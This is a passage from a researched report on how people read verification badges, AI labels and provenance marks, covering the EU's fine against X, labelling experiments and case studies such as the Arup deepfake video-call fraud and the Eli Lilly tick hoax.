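
X also made subscribers' replies more visible, with a bigger boost for more expensive subscriptions, so an impersonator could buy a larger audience along with the appearance of a verified account. Users who wanted to know what the tick meant had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page.

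### X's reply and the appeal

X disputed nearly every part of the case. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), it argued that the law was unclear, users generally knew what the tick now meant, and the evidence, including a survey, was inadequate. It also argued that Twitter's old verification policy had shortcomings and that some mistakes were inevitable. The Commission rejected these arguments.

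The most relevant defence of Twitter's paid badge is that users know it is for sale, because a badge can't mislead people who know that. But this is hard to reconcile with a design that kept the word "verified" and put the explanation three clicks away. A weaker defence is that the old system had faults. Twitter may well have verified some accounts badly, but it is still inaccurate to call an account verified when the company has barely checked who owns it.

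X, xAI Holdings and Musk filed three appeals with the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, as reported in Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The grounds they cite include an inadequate investigation, a misreading of the law and a biased prosecution, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that by July, X had changed the tick's description from "verified" to "premium". The new wording is more accurate, but it helps only people who read it. The Commission accepted a wider plan that month, but the measures listed in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) concern advertising records and researchers' access to data. Later in July, Samyn and Rossetti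 still objected that the badge looked the same as before, and they called on X to change how its algorithm treats accounts with the badge.

The appeals continued despite the plan. On 24 September, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X in court, arguing that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that the Commission had "a solid case" and was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The General Court had not yet ruled.

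## How do people read labels, badges and missing labels?

X argued that its users generally knew what a blue tick meant. Researchers have tested how people interpret similar marks, namely fact-check warnings, AI labels and displays of a file's provenance. In some experiments, people used an AI label to decide whether a story was true, although the label only describes how the picture was made. Some people also found a missing label mildly reassuring. Most of the effects are small, and in several studies people doubted true things more readily than they believed false ones.

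### What viewers know about the check

A viewer is naive about a check if they don't know what it tests. Being naive in this sense has nothing to do with intelligence. For example, a photographer who can spot a badly retouched sky may not know that a validator ignores the caption.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports on five focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the US, who were fairly comfortable with technology. When asked how a platform might identify AI pictures, many suggested detectors but few mentioned metadata, which several platforms already use. Some were surprised at how easily people can remove metadata, and a few hadn't realised that a platform could wrongly label a real photograph. One participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not", but no label now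 in use can remove the need to question that.

### Why a pass is persuasive

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, set out truth-default theory in a 2014 paper and his 2019 book *Duped*. According to the theory, people presume that others are honest and don't actively consider deception until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie. Levine thinks this default serves people well, because most messages are honest and nobody has time to check them all. If he is right, most viewers will believe the flood picture without any check, and a pass will matter mainly to those who are already suspicious, because it gives them a reason to stop doubting.

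Lie-detection experiments support the theory. In a 2006 review, Bond and DePaulo found that people leaned towards belief, correctly judging 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. In *Deepfakes*, a student dissertation at the London School of Economics, 163 participants showed a similar tendency when they sorted 16 video clips, half of them fake, and called too many real.

With news, people often err in the other direction. Pfänder and Altay's review of 67 papers, which Höltervennhoff's team cites, found that people were more prone to doubt true news than to believe false news. This is consistent with Levine's theory, which predicts that people will stop believing by default once they know that some items may be false, as participants in such studies do. But this also makes the theory hard to test, because asking people whether a picture is real gives them a reason to wonder, and nobody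 asks them that as they scroll through a feed.

Another explanation is that people judge by quick cues. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) summarises the MAIN model, a theory in which a cue that a machine was involved brings to mind the viewer's existing beliefs about machines. The viewer applies those beliefs before examining the content. Picture quality can also act as a cue. Rossi and Mottelson (2026) found that distortions and deepfake flaws made videos less credible, so a genuine but shaky clip from a bystander's phone could also seem less credible.

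People probably take in some of what a label means, rather than responding only to its presence. In an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, cited in Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, "Manipulated" had about twice the effect of "AI-generated". *Implied Authenticity Effect?* itself found that "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels reduced belief in AI pictures by practically the same amount. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan suggest that people treat either label as a general warning, but the explanatory text under both labels mentioned AI, so the labels differed less than their headings did.

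A third explanation, over-reliance on automated aids, comes from research on pilots and other operators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid were more likely to miss the event than students who had only their instruments. Some also followed the aid's prompts when their instruments contradicted it. Believing an unlabelled fake resembles the first error, because viewers who expect a warning may look less carefully when none appears. Dismissing a real photograph because it has an AI label resembles the second.

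People can also trust automated aids too little. Dietvorst and colleagues, whom Höltervennhoff's team cites, found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. A viewer who notices an obviously AI-generated picture without a label may therefore stop paying attention to labels.

### Labels on true and false claims

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran an online survey that separates a label's effect on fakes from its effect on other posts. The 1,354 participants, half from the US and half from the EU, each saw the same 24 social media posts in random order. Each post paired a true or false claim with a human-made or AI picture, with six posts for each of the four combinations. For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim, such as whether a mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham,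 and rated their confidence.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The control group saw no labels. The second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on all 12 AI pictures. In the third group, a third of the posts were mislabelled: four AI pictures had no label, and four human-made pictures had a false one. The researchers told the second and third groups that the platform labels images that might be AI-generated. They told the control group only that posts might contain such images.

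The next table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group. The researchers report the first change, in which the share of false claims correctly rejected rose from 82.1% to 84.9% when an AI picture had a label. The sizes of the other changes are approximate, calculated from their regression coefficients.

| Claim and picture | Change in belief when labels were in use | Effect on accuracy |
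|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | Down about 3 percentage points | Better |
| True claim, AI picture | Down about 5 points | Worse |
| False claim, human-made picture | Up about 3 points | Worse |
| True claim, human-made picture | No significant change | None |

Labels had the effect regulators hope for in the first row, but people became more likely to believe false claims shown with ordinary photographs. The five-year-old picture of Mill Street belongs in the third row, and a platform that works correctly will never put an AI label on it.

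To measure the overall effect, the researchers calculated each person's sensitivity, a measure of how well someone tells true claims from false ones:

sensitivity = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and a sensitivity of zero means the person believes true and false claims equally often. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The difference is small, about a twentieth of a standard deviation by the researchers' measure, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Combined with the study's figure for participants' overall scepticism, these averages correspond roughly to believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them.

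Even without labels, participants rejected more than half of the true claims, so they were hardly presuming honesty. But they had been told that the task was to identify posts with false claims, which may have made them more suspicious.

People leaned towards "false" when they saw a label and, for false claims with human-made pictures, towards "true" when they didn't. This pattern is stronger evidence than the drop in sensitivity that people used labels as a cue to whether a claim was true. If labels had made people think harder about every post, accuracy should have risen for all four kinds of post. If labels had made them look harder at the labelled posts, they should have judged both true and false claims with AI pictures more accurately. People in the mislabelled group used labels the same way, so when an AI picture was missing its label, they lost the protection the label gave against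 false claims.

The study's design makes the label look like a worse guide to truth than it is. Half the claims with AI pictures were true, so a label told participants nothing about whether a claim was true. The researchers couldn't find enough true posts with AI pictures on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false ones to make them true. On a real platform, realistic AI pictures of news events may well accompany false claims more often than true ones, and a label would then be some evidence against the claim. The increased belief in false claims with human-made pictures is harder to attribute to the design, because out-of-context photographs remain common.

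Participants' own accounts don't match their behaviour very well. About two-thirds of the group whose labels were all correct thought they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures. Labels still influenced their answers. 58% of those who saw labels said the labels had influenced them, and about three-quarters wanted labels on real platforms. Labels had no measurable effect on how confident people were.

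### The implied truth effect

Research on fact-checking offers a precedent for the extra belief in unlabelled posts. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) argued that if a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, readers may assume that the headlines without warnings have passed a check. They tested this in 2017 on 5,271 Americans, who each rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. In one group, six of the false headlines had Facebook's warning at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers".

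On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. For headlines without a warning, perceived accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 if they were false and from 0.530 to 0.542 if they were true. This rise, the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the drop caused by the warning. Of the participants asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

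A second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The stamp reduced the proportion of false headlines they would consider sharing from 29.8% to 16.1%, but for false headlines left unstamped, the proportion rose to 36.2%. These effects were larger than in the first experiment, probably because the stamp was much more noticeable and the instructions explained how fact-checkers assigned it.

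Pennycook and colleagues use Bayes's theorem to show that a perfectly rational reader should also trust a headline more when it has no warning. Half of all the headlines in their first experiment were true, but among the 18 without a warning, 12 (67%) were true. Participants were right to trust these headlines more, and their trust rose by only about one point on a 100-point scale. However, the false headlines that fact-checkers missed benefit as much as the true ones.

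Pawelczyk and colleagues looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures made or altered with AI. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the AI pictures. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had happened.

Labels reduced belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, or about two points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers analysed real and AI pictures separately, the rise was statistically significant only for the real ones, at 2.4 points. The 1.1-point rise for unlabelled AI pictures could have been chance. This is somewhat reassuring, since more belief in real photographs is a benefit, but the study was too small to establish whether the rise differs between the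 two kinds of picture.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of whether partial labelling does more harm than good. A label lowered belief in an AI picture by about nine points and raised belief in an unlabelled one by between one and two. If those effects were the same at any level of coverage, average belief in AI pictures would fall once a platform labelled about 11% to 17% of them. The audited platforms labelled about a third of deepfakes, so by this estimate their labels reduce belief in AI pictures overall. However, a deceiver who keeps a fake unlabelled still benefits from the small increase in belief. The average also leaves out false claims made with real photographs, where Höltervennhoff's team found that labelling did harm.

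*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger survey experiments, with 11,044 people in total, that support the effect. When only some AI pictures in a set of political news posts had labels, participants rated the unlabelled content as more authentic. Labels also made participants less willing to believe or share posts with AI pictures, even when the claims were true.

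Other studies found no such effect. In the London dissertation, warnings on four of eight deepfakes did not help people identify fakes or make the remaining videos seem more real. But with 163 participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in Germany. Altay and Gilardi's 2024 study of AI labels on headlines also found no increase in belief in the unlabelled ones. Höltervennhoff's team suggests that pictures may work differently from text.

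AI labels don't seem to make people distrustful in general. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about a proposed universal basic income. Disclosing that ChatGPT had written it lowered its perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale, but people were no more worried about online misinformation afterwards.

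### When people believe the warning but use the content anyway

The studies so far suggest that people rely too much on labels. In other studies, people accepted a label and the content still influenced them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed each participant a single video in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing. The experiments test whether a warning stops a video from influencing people who know it is fake. They don't test the implied truth effect, because nobody saw a mixture of labelled and unlabelled videos.

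In the second of three experiments, 275 Americans watched a fictional official apparently admit to taking a bribe, then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The table gives the average ratings for the deepfake and for a real video of an actor performing the same script. In a control version, background noise hid the confession.

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
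|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Warning that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group, which never heard the confession, averaged −0.29. A specific warning therefore removed about 60% of the deepfake's influence, but people who received it were still noticeably more inclined than the control group to think the official guilty. Across the experiments, the influence persisted even among participants who believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they had been asked to judge, because the official was fictional.

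The last column shows how warnings affected trust in genuine footage. Just mentioning that deepfakes exist made people less willing to act on a real confession. A false warning that the real video was a deepfake also made it seem more fake in this experiment. A similar false warning had no significant effect in the third experiment, which used a different video and British participants. A false label can therefore discredit real footage, but doesn't always do so.

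Labels on text sometimes have even less influence. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. Most participants believed the labels, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026), but the labels made no difference to how far the messages changed their views. That may be reasonable, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph's value as evidence depends on a camera having been there.

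In *From AI labels to trust* (2026), participants rated AI videos with a label as less authentic, but the label had no direct effect on their trust or on their intention to share. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made accurate science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, the experiment used only eight posts, all written by GPT-4, so the result may depend heavily on those particular posts. The result for false posts contradicts the finding by Höltervennhoff's team that labels on pictures reduced belief in false claims.

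Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* that warnings also didn't enable people to look more closely and find a fake's irregularities for themselves. Viewers who accept a warning are therefore trusting whoever issued it, and those who think the platform is politically biased may dismiss it.

### Displays of a file's history

A provenance display gives viewers more information than an AI label, such as who made a picture and what they changed. The best-known early experiment on these displays is *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, including Andy Parsons of Adobe. They showed 595 people in the US and the UK a simulated social media feed with C2PA-style records attached to the pictures and videos.

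The records often made people trust deceptive media less, particularly when a record showed that somebody had combined several pictures into one. But when the display indicated that a record was incomplete or invalid, some people stopped believing honest media. They confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. The same confusion could easily lead people to doubt the Arizona election image, whose credentials stopped validating after a year. It could also lead them to believe a false caption because the photograph's record is valid.

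The experiment tested an early design before platforms began showing Content Credentials to large audiences, and its participants had probably never seen such a display. Later research has concentrated on AI labels, with much less on complete provenance records. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) tested a more detailed display that let creators list the AI techniques they had used, explain why, and mark the altered parts of a picture. Fifteen viewers examined pictures related to the US-Iran conflict. They consulted the explanations and became more aware of partial edits, but those who thought well of the disclosure didn't consistently trust the picture. This suggests that people can judge the disclosure and the picture separately when the display gives them enough detail, although examining pictures in a supervised study of 15 people is very different from seeing them for a few seconds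 in a feed.

More detail also has drawbacks. LeeYouk cites research on news disclosures in which readers said they preferred detailed explanations of how a newsroom had used AI. Readers who got these explanations checked sources more often, but trusted the news less and were less likely to subscribe.

### The browser padlock

Web browsers had already displayed a mark that people misread for decades. From the 1990s, a padlock beside a web address meant that the connection was encrypted and that the site held a valid certificate for that address. Others on the network couldn't read or alter what passed between the user and the site. The padlock didn't show that the site's owner was honest, since a fraudster could get a certificate for a fraudulent address as easily as a bank could for its own.

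Browsers displayed a padlock icon when the connection to a website was encrypted, but many users took it to mean that the site was safe. In 2019, the FBI warned the public not to trust a website just because it had a padlock. Google's Chrome team reported in 2023 that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood the icon's precise meaning. The team also noted that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used encrypted connections and so had the padlock too.

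Chrome replaced the padlock in September 2023 with an icon of two sliders, which opens the site's settings and doesn't suggest safety. One reason was that people misunderstood the padlock. The other was that more than 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows were encrypted, so encryption no longer needed its own icon. Chrome kept a "Not secure" warning for unencrypted pages.

A Content Credentials badge can lead people to make the same mistake, because it confirms a technical property that both honest and dishonest people can obtain. But platforms can't yet copy Chrome's solution. A browser can warn about unencrypted pages because few legitimate sites still use them. Most genuine photographs still reach viewers without credentials, so a similar warning on unsigned pictures would discredit bystanders with ordinary phones as well as forgers.

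Naming the signer may not help much either. Browsers once showed a company's legal name in the address bar if the company had passed a stricter identity check. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google found that people behaved much the same when the name was missing, and Chrome moved it out of the address bar that year. If people overlook a bank's name before typing a password, they will probably also overlook the name of an editing program beside a picture.

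### False marks of authenticity

No published experiment appears to have directly tested how much a false "authentic" mark increases belief in a fabricated news picture. Researchers have put AI labels on real pictures and left fakes unlabelled, but neither is the same as telling viewers that a fake is genuine.

In the closest test, a laboratory study by Mitrevska and colleagues, thirty people looked at real and AI-generated faces with no label, a "Made with AI" label or a "Made by a human" label while the researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Compared with unlabelled faces, faces with the wrong label produced a stronger P3, a brain signal associated with revising an earlier interpretation. Brain responses to real and AI-generated faces didn't clearly differ.

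The choice of pictures casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that viewers had little basis for rejecting a wrong label. In a preliminary study, they asked 169 people to rate faces and kept the AI faces that people reliably recognised as artificial. A "Made by a human" label on such a face contradicts what most viewers can see, which may be why the mismatch registered. A false label on a convincing fake might produce no sense of conflict. The study also didn't measure whether people believed the label.

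More is known about accurate marks. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) correctly labelled videos of President Biden as real or deepfake. Their 204 participants later identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos. People evidently remember how videos were labelled, which would work against them if the labels were wrong.

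In one condition of their second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE" and most of the false ones "FALSE". People would consider sharing 46.0% of the true headlines with the stamp, up from 40.9% without it. A "TRUE" stamp on a false headline would presumably also increase sharing, at least among people with no other reason to doubt the headline.

The added stamps also eliminated the implied truth effect, because readers could now see that a headline without a stamp was unchecked. Pawelczyk's team suggests testing a "Human-made" label for the same reason, and Höltervennhoff's team recommends exploring ways to certify authentic content. But the stamps slightly reversed the effect, making people less willing to share unstamped headlines than they would have been without any stamps. Marking photographs would likewise make people less willing to share genuine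 pictures without a mark, while a forger with a working signing key could still get a mark for a fake.

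## Have real deceptions depended on a check that passed?

A false mark of authenticity can persuade people in principle, but showing that deceivers have benefited from one requires evidence that a check passed, that the victim relied on the result, and that both happened before the harm. Of five well-documented cases, only the first comes close to meeting all three conditions.

| Case | What seemed to confirm the fake | Role of the check |
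|---|---|---|
| Fraud against Arup, 2024 | A video call with familiar faces and voices | Established, since the call overcame the victim's suspicion |
| Eli Lilly hoax, 2022 | A paid blue tick | Inferred |
| False Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Blue ticks on several accounts that shared it | Inferred, on weaker grounds |
| Fabricated WIRED article, 2025 | Two AI detectors | They were wrong, but an editor ran them only after publication |
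| Court videos in *Mendones*, 2025 | Details of the phone that supposedly recorded one | The judge wasn't persuaded |

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. It mentioned a confidential transaction, and he suspected phishing. According to the police account summarised in a University of Hong Kong notice, *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised, and he dismissed his doubts. Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024) reports a police superintendent as saying that everyone else on the call was an impersonation.

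The employee then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Prakash (2024), in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*, reports that the employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. About a week passed between the first contact and the company's investigation. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

The employee used the call, rather than any software, to check whether the email was authentic. His doubts were gone after the call, which is unusually direct evidence that it mattered. But the evidence is second-hand, through the police, and the apparent seniority of the person giving the orders must have helped too.

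A video call is convincing partly because the people on screen can respond, but in this call they couldn't. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to legislators that doesn't name Arup, explains that the fraudsters had pre-recorded the conference, probably using public videos of the officer they impersonated. They gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Asking the finance chief a question would probably have exposed the recording.

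According to the reply, the police had recorded only two other deepfake frauds since 2023. In May 2024, a fake finance chief spoke to a trading company employee by video for nearly 30 minutes and told them to transfer nearly HK$4 million. Earlier, the police had arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. The loan fraud may be the closest to a fake defeating an automated check, because an online lender might well compare an applicant's face with an identity document, but this is a guess because the reply doesn't describe the lenders' checks.

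### Two hoaxes and the paid tick

On 10 November 2022, a Twitter account with the display name "Eli Lilly and Company" announced that insulin was now free. The account didn't belong to Eli Lilly, which sells insulin, but it had a blue tick, which Twitter had begun offering to anyone who paid $8 a month. Mollman (2022), in *No, insulin is not free*, notes that Twitter had promised subscribers the same mark as "the celebrities, companies, and politicians you already follow". Readers therefore had good reason to think the company had made the announcement.

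Nobody knows how many people believed the fake Lilly tweet. Snopes counted nearly 20,000 retweets, quotes and likes, but also pointed out that the account's profile described it as a parody, so some of those users may have shared the tweet as a joke. Lilly exposed the hoax the same day by apologising from its real account for the "misleading message".

The harm most often attributed to the hoax is a fall in Lilly's share price that cut the company's value by billions of dollars. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023), a study of how users perceive such badges, calls the causal link "difficult to ascertain". The timing makes the link even more doubtful, though accounts of it differ. According to the study, the shares had already fallen when Twitter took the account down, about eight hours after the post. But Semafor's *Eli Lilly stock price tumbles after fake tweet* dates the post to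 Thursday and the fall to Friday, by which time Lilly had corrected the claim and the account's posts were private. If Semafor is right, hardly any investors could still have believed that insulin was free. Investors may have been reacting to the public anger over insulin prices that the hoax stirred up, or to something unrelated.

The second hoax began on 22 May 2023, when a Facebook user posted an image of black smoke beside an office building and claimed that it was near the Pentagon. The image soon reached Twitter, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, briefly fell by about 0.3%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), the accounts that spread the image included the financial site ZeroHedge, which paid for its verification tick, and "Bloomberg Feed", a paid account with no connection to Bloomberg News.

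People exposed this fake the same morning, mostly without technical tools. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public information, noticed that a fence melted into the crowd barriers and that no other pictures or witnesses had appeared. The local fire department denied any explosion. The forensics expert Hany Farid also observed that the windows didn't match photographs of the real building (Marcelo, 2023, *Fake Image of Pentagon Explosion Briefly Sends Jitters Through Stock Market*).

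Many of the accounts that shared the picture had ticks, but at least one of those ticks correctly identified its account. NPR's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) reports that one was the genuine account of RT, the Russian state-backed broadcaster, which had more than three million followers. The market may also have fallen without anyone believing the picture. A market commentator told Marcelo that programs which trade automatically on headlines cause many such moves, and these programs may not check for ticks.

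### Detectors and the invented journalist

The WIRED case is the only one of the five in which an AI detector passed the fake. On 7 May 2025, the technology magazine published a freelance article under the byline Margaux Blanchard. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes WIRED's explanation that editing had "raised no alarms" and that the writer responded to notes promptly and amiably. The writer then did not supply the details WIRED's payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque.

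A suspicious WIRED editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. A closer look at the story's details and further correspondence then convinced the magazine that the article was an AI fabrication, according to the account quoted by Press Gazette. The damage was mainly to reputations, and it extended beyond WIRED. Press Gazette's *Wired and Business Insider remove AI written freelance articles* describes similar removals at other publications, including that of a piece for Index on Censorship that quoted named experts with no online profiles.

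So two detectors did pass a fabrication as genuine during a real deception, though it was text rather than a picture or recording. The results can't have led WIRED to publish it, because nobody there used the detectors until afterwards, and the editors overrode the result. Without the payment problem, an editor might have accepted the two clean results as conclusive.

### Fabricated testimony in court

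In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, self-represented claimants submitted two fabricated videos while asking the judge to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that Judge Victoria Kolakowski found the speaker monotone and "generally robotic", with no pauses where a person would pause, and that the mouth didn't match the words.

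The judge ordered the claimants to explain. Part of their answer, quoted by EDRM, was that an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had captured the evidence. According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), she responded that even if that metadata was true, Apple had introduced its AI features only with iOS 18 and on much newer phones. The technical details therefore undermined the claimants' account, and she didn't have to establish whether the details were genuine.

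The judge dismissed the case in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in November, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. The deception failed, so the harm was the time the court and the other side lost. Such cases still appear to be rare. Deepfake allegations have affected very few cases so far, with "staggeringly inconsistent results", according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal. Some of those allegations concern real recordings. The journal cites *Huang v. Tesla*, which involved a video of Elon Musk, among cases where judges showed strong displeasure at a party for alleging a deepfake without basis.

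### Demonstrations and deceptions

None of these deceptions involved a forged or misleading Content Credential. Horshack's flying pug and Buchanan's Pixel picture did pass validation, but their makers published them to expose weaknesses. They prove that such a deception is possible, but not that anyone has carried one out. A successful forger would have no reason to announce it, so the lack of an example among a handful of famous cases is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

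Chatbot errors are harder to classify. In Full Fact's trial, several chatbots said the fake picture of a Ryanair window was real. The picture was circulating in public at the time, but the questions came from Full Fact's reporters. Other people probably asked similar questions and got similar answers, but the trial can't show that a chatbot's answer led anyone to believe the picture.

Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, describes an error in a test that had no victim. The test image, made with Google's own AI, showed Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot. Gemini wrongly answered that somebody had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men. Such an answer could be more persuasive than a plain pass, because a chatbot that catches the absurd part of a fake appears to have checked the rest.

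Checks have also falsely rejected real posts. Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's SynthID detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. A rival could have used those results to accuse a politician of lying. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

### Do deceivers need to pass a check?

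Nobody in the five cases had to defeat a signature or watermark. Some people conclude that technical checks matter little, because simple edits, old footage or the voice of someone the victim trusts are enough for most deceivers.

*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) supports this view, although its own argument is a narrower one about research priorities. Raza classified 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 71% concerned manipulated video of public figures. The largest harms came instead from sexual images that people make of classmates and acquaintances without consent, and from scam calls that use a cloned voice.

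An authenticity check offers little help in either situation. Raza argues that workable recourse and platforms' ability to stop the spread matter more to the victim of an intimate fake than whether a detector later identifies it. A parent who hears a daughter's voice on the phone has no signed file to verify.

Raza also finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively altered a national election in 2024. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users identified most of the political fakes that circulated. Fact-checkers used context to flag a fake recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka that appeared shortly before the country's 2023 election. Reporters and law enforcement traced a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. If detectors had so little to do with exposing these fakes, the people who made them would have gained little by fooling a detector.

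This record contains only the fakes that somebody caught. A video that fooled every detector and journalist would still count as real. Raza acknowledges that the harm data are incomplete and that the 2028 elections may be different. The paper uses the Arup fraud to illustrate the need for tools that detect cloned voices during live calls, but according to the Hong Kong Government, the call was a recording. Such a tool might still have helped, but the case is at least as good an argument for asking callers questions.

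### What people in Sudan went by

In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied Sudan's civil war, where most disinformation was false text or media taken out of context and AI fakes were fairly rare. One such fake was a recording that an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024, supposedly of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, discussing an attack on civilians. A Sudanese fact-checking organisation found that it was AI-generated.

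Among 106 of the most-liked replies, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% expressed trust. Of the reasons for distrust that Mohamed coded, 37% concerned the poster's reputation or motives and only 10.3% concerned the use of AI. Another 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording but rejected the caption, often defending what they thought the general had said. Mohamed counted these people as distrustful even though the fake had fooled them, so the 9.4% figure underestimates how many people took the recording for real.

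Politics and reputation also influenced how people treated genuine media. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that an embarrassing recording of him was AI-generated. It was authentic, and only 1.9% of 105 replies accepted his excuse. But when supporters of the army spread a rumour that the rival commander, Hemedti, was dead, many people dismissed new footage of him as fake. Deepfake detection contradicted the rumour. Of 378 survey respondents who had seen a video of him since hearing the rumour, 47.4% still disbelieved the video or weren't sure. They may not have heard about the detection results, but an accurate check evidently doesn't help much if people never hear about it or don't want to believe it.

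Comments are a poor measure of belief, as Mohamed accepts. Someone may attack a post out of loyalty while privately suspecting it is true. The analysis also covers only the popular replies to two posts. Even so, its findings make it hard to argue that a watermark or signed manifest would have settled many of these disputes.

### Why more checking could attract more forgery

Deceivers' current strategies reflect the checks people now use. Mohamed calls the public's apparent resistance in Sudan "a misleading sense of safety", because people rejected the fake recording largely for political reasons. A more realistic fake that suited their politics might do much better. The study also warns that technical measures for tracing content have security flaws that malicious actors can exploit.

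A forged credential helps a forger little while almost nobody looks at credentials. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people see a generated picture of a flood in Mill Street, and that a forged credential raises belief by 20 percentage points among those who look at the credential. The forger gains 200 believers if 1% of viewers look, and 10,000 for the same work if half do. Once most genuine photographs have credentials, a forger may also need one to avoid suspicion.

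Twitter's tick is a small historical test of this reasoning. The company had spent years giving the mark a meaning, and then, on 5 November 2022, it announced a cheap subscription that included it. Within a week, impersonators had used the tick to pose as Eli Lilly, Lockheed Martin, Nintendo and the basketball player LeBron James, and by 11 November the subscription was unavailable. Many of them were pranksters, but they chose the tick because people trusted it. A false Content Credential is harder to get than the tick, which Twitter sold, because it takes a compromised device, a stolen key or a signer willing to vouch for something untrue.

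A forged credential can also be useful before the public starts checking credentials, because a deceiver may need to convince only one person. Arup's fraudsters obtained HK$200 million by convincing one employee. Someone who wants the local newspaper to print the flood picture likewise has to satisfy one picture editor. If she runs a validator on everything readers send in, forging a credential is worthwhile even if none of her readers has heard of C2PA.

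## Which measures reduce false acceptance, and what do they cost?

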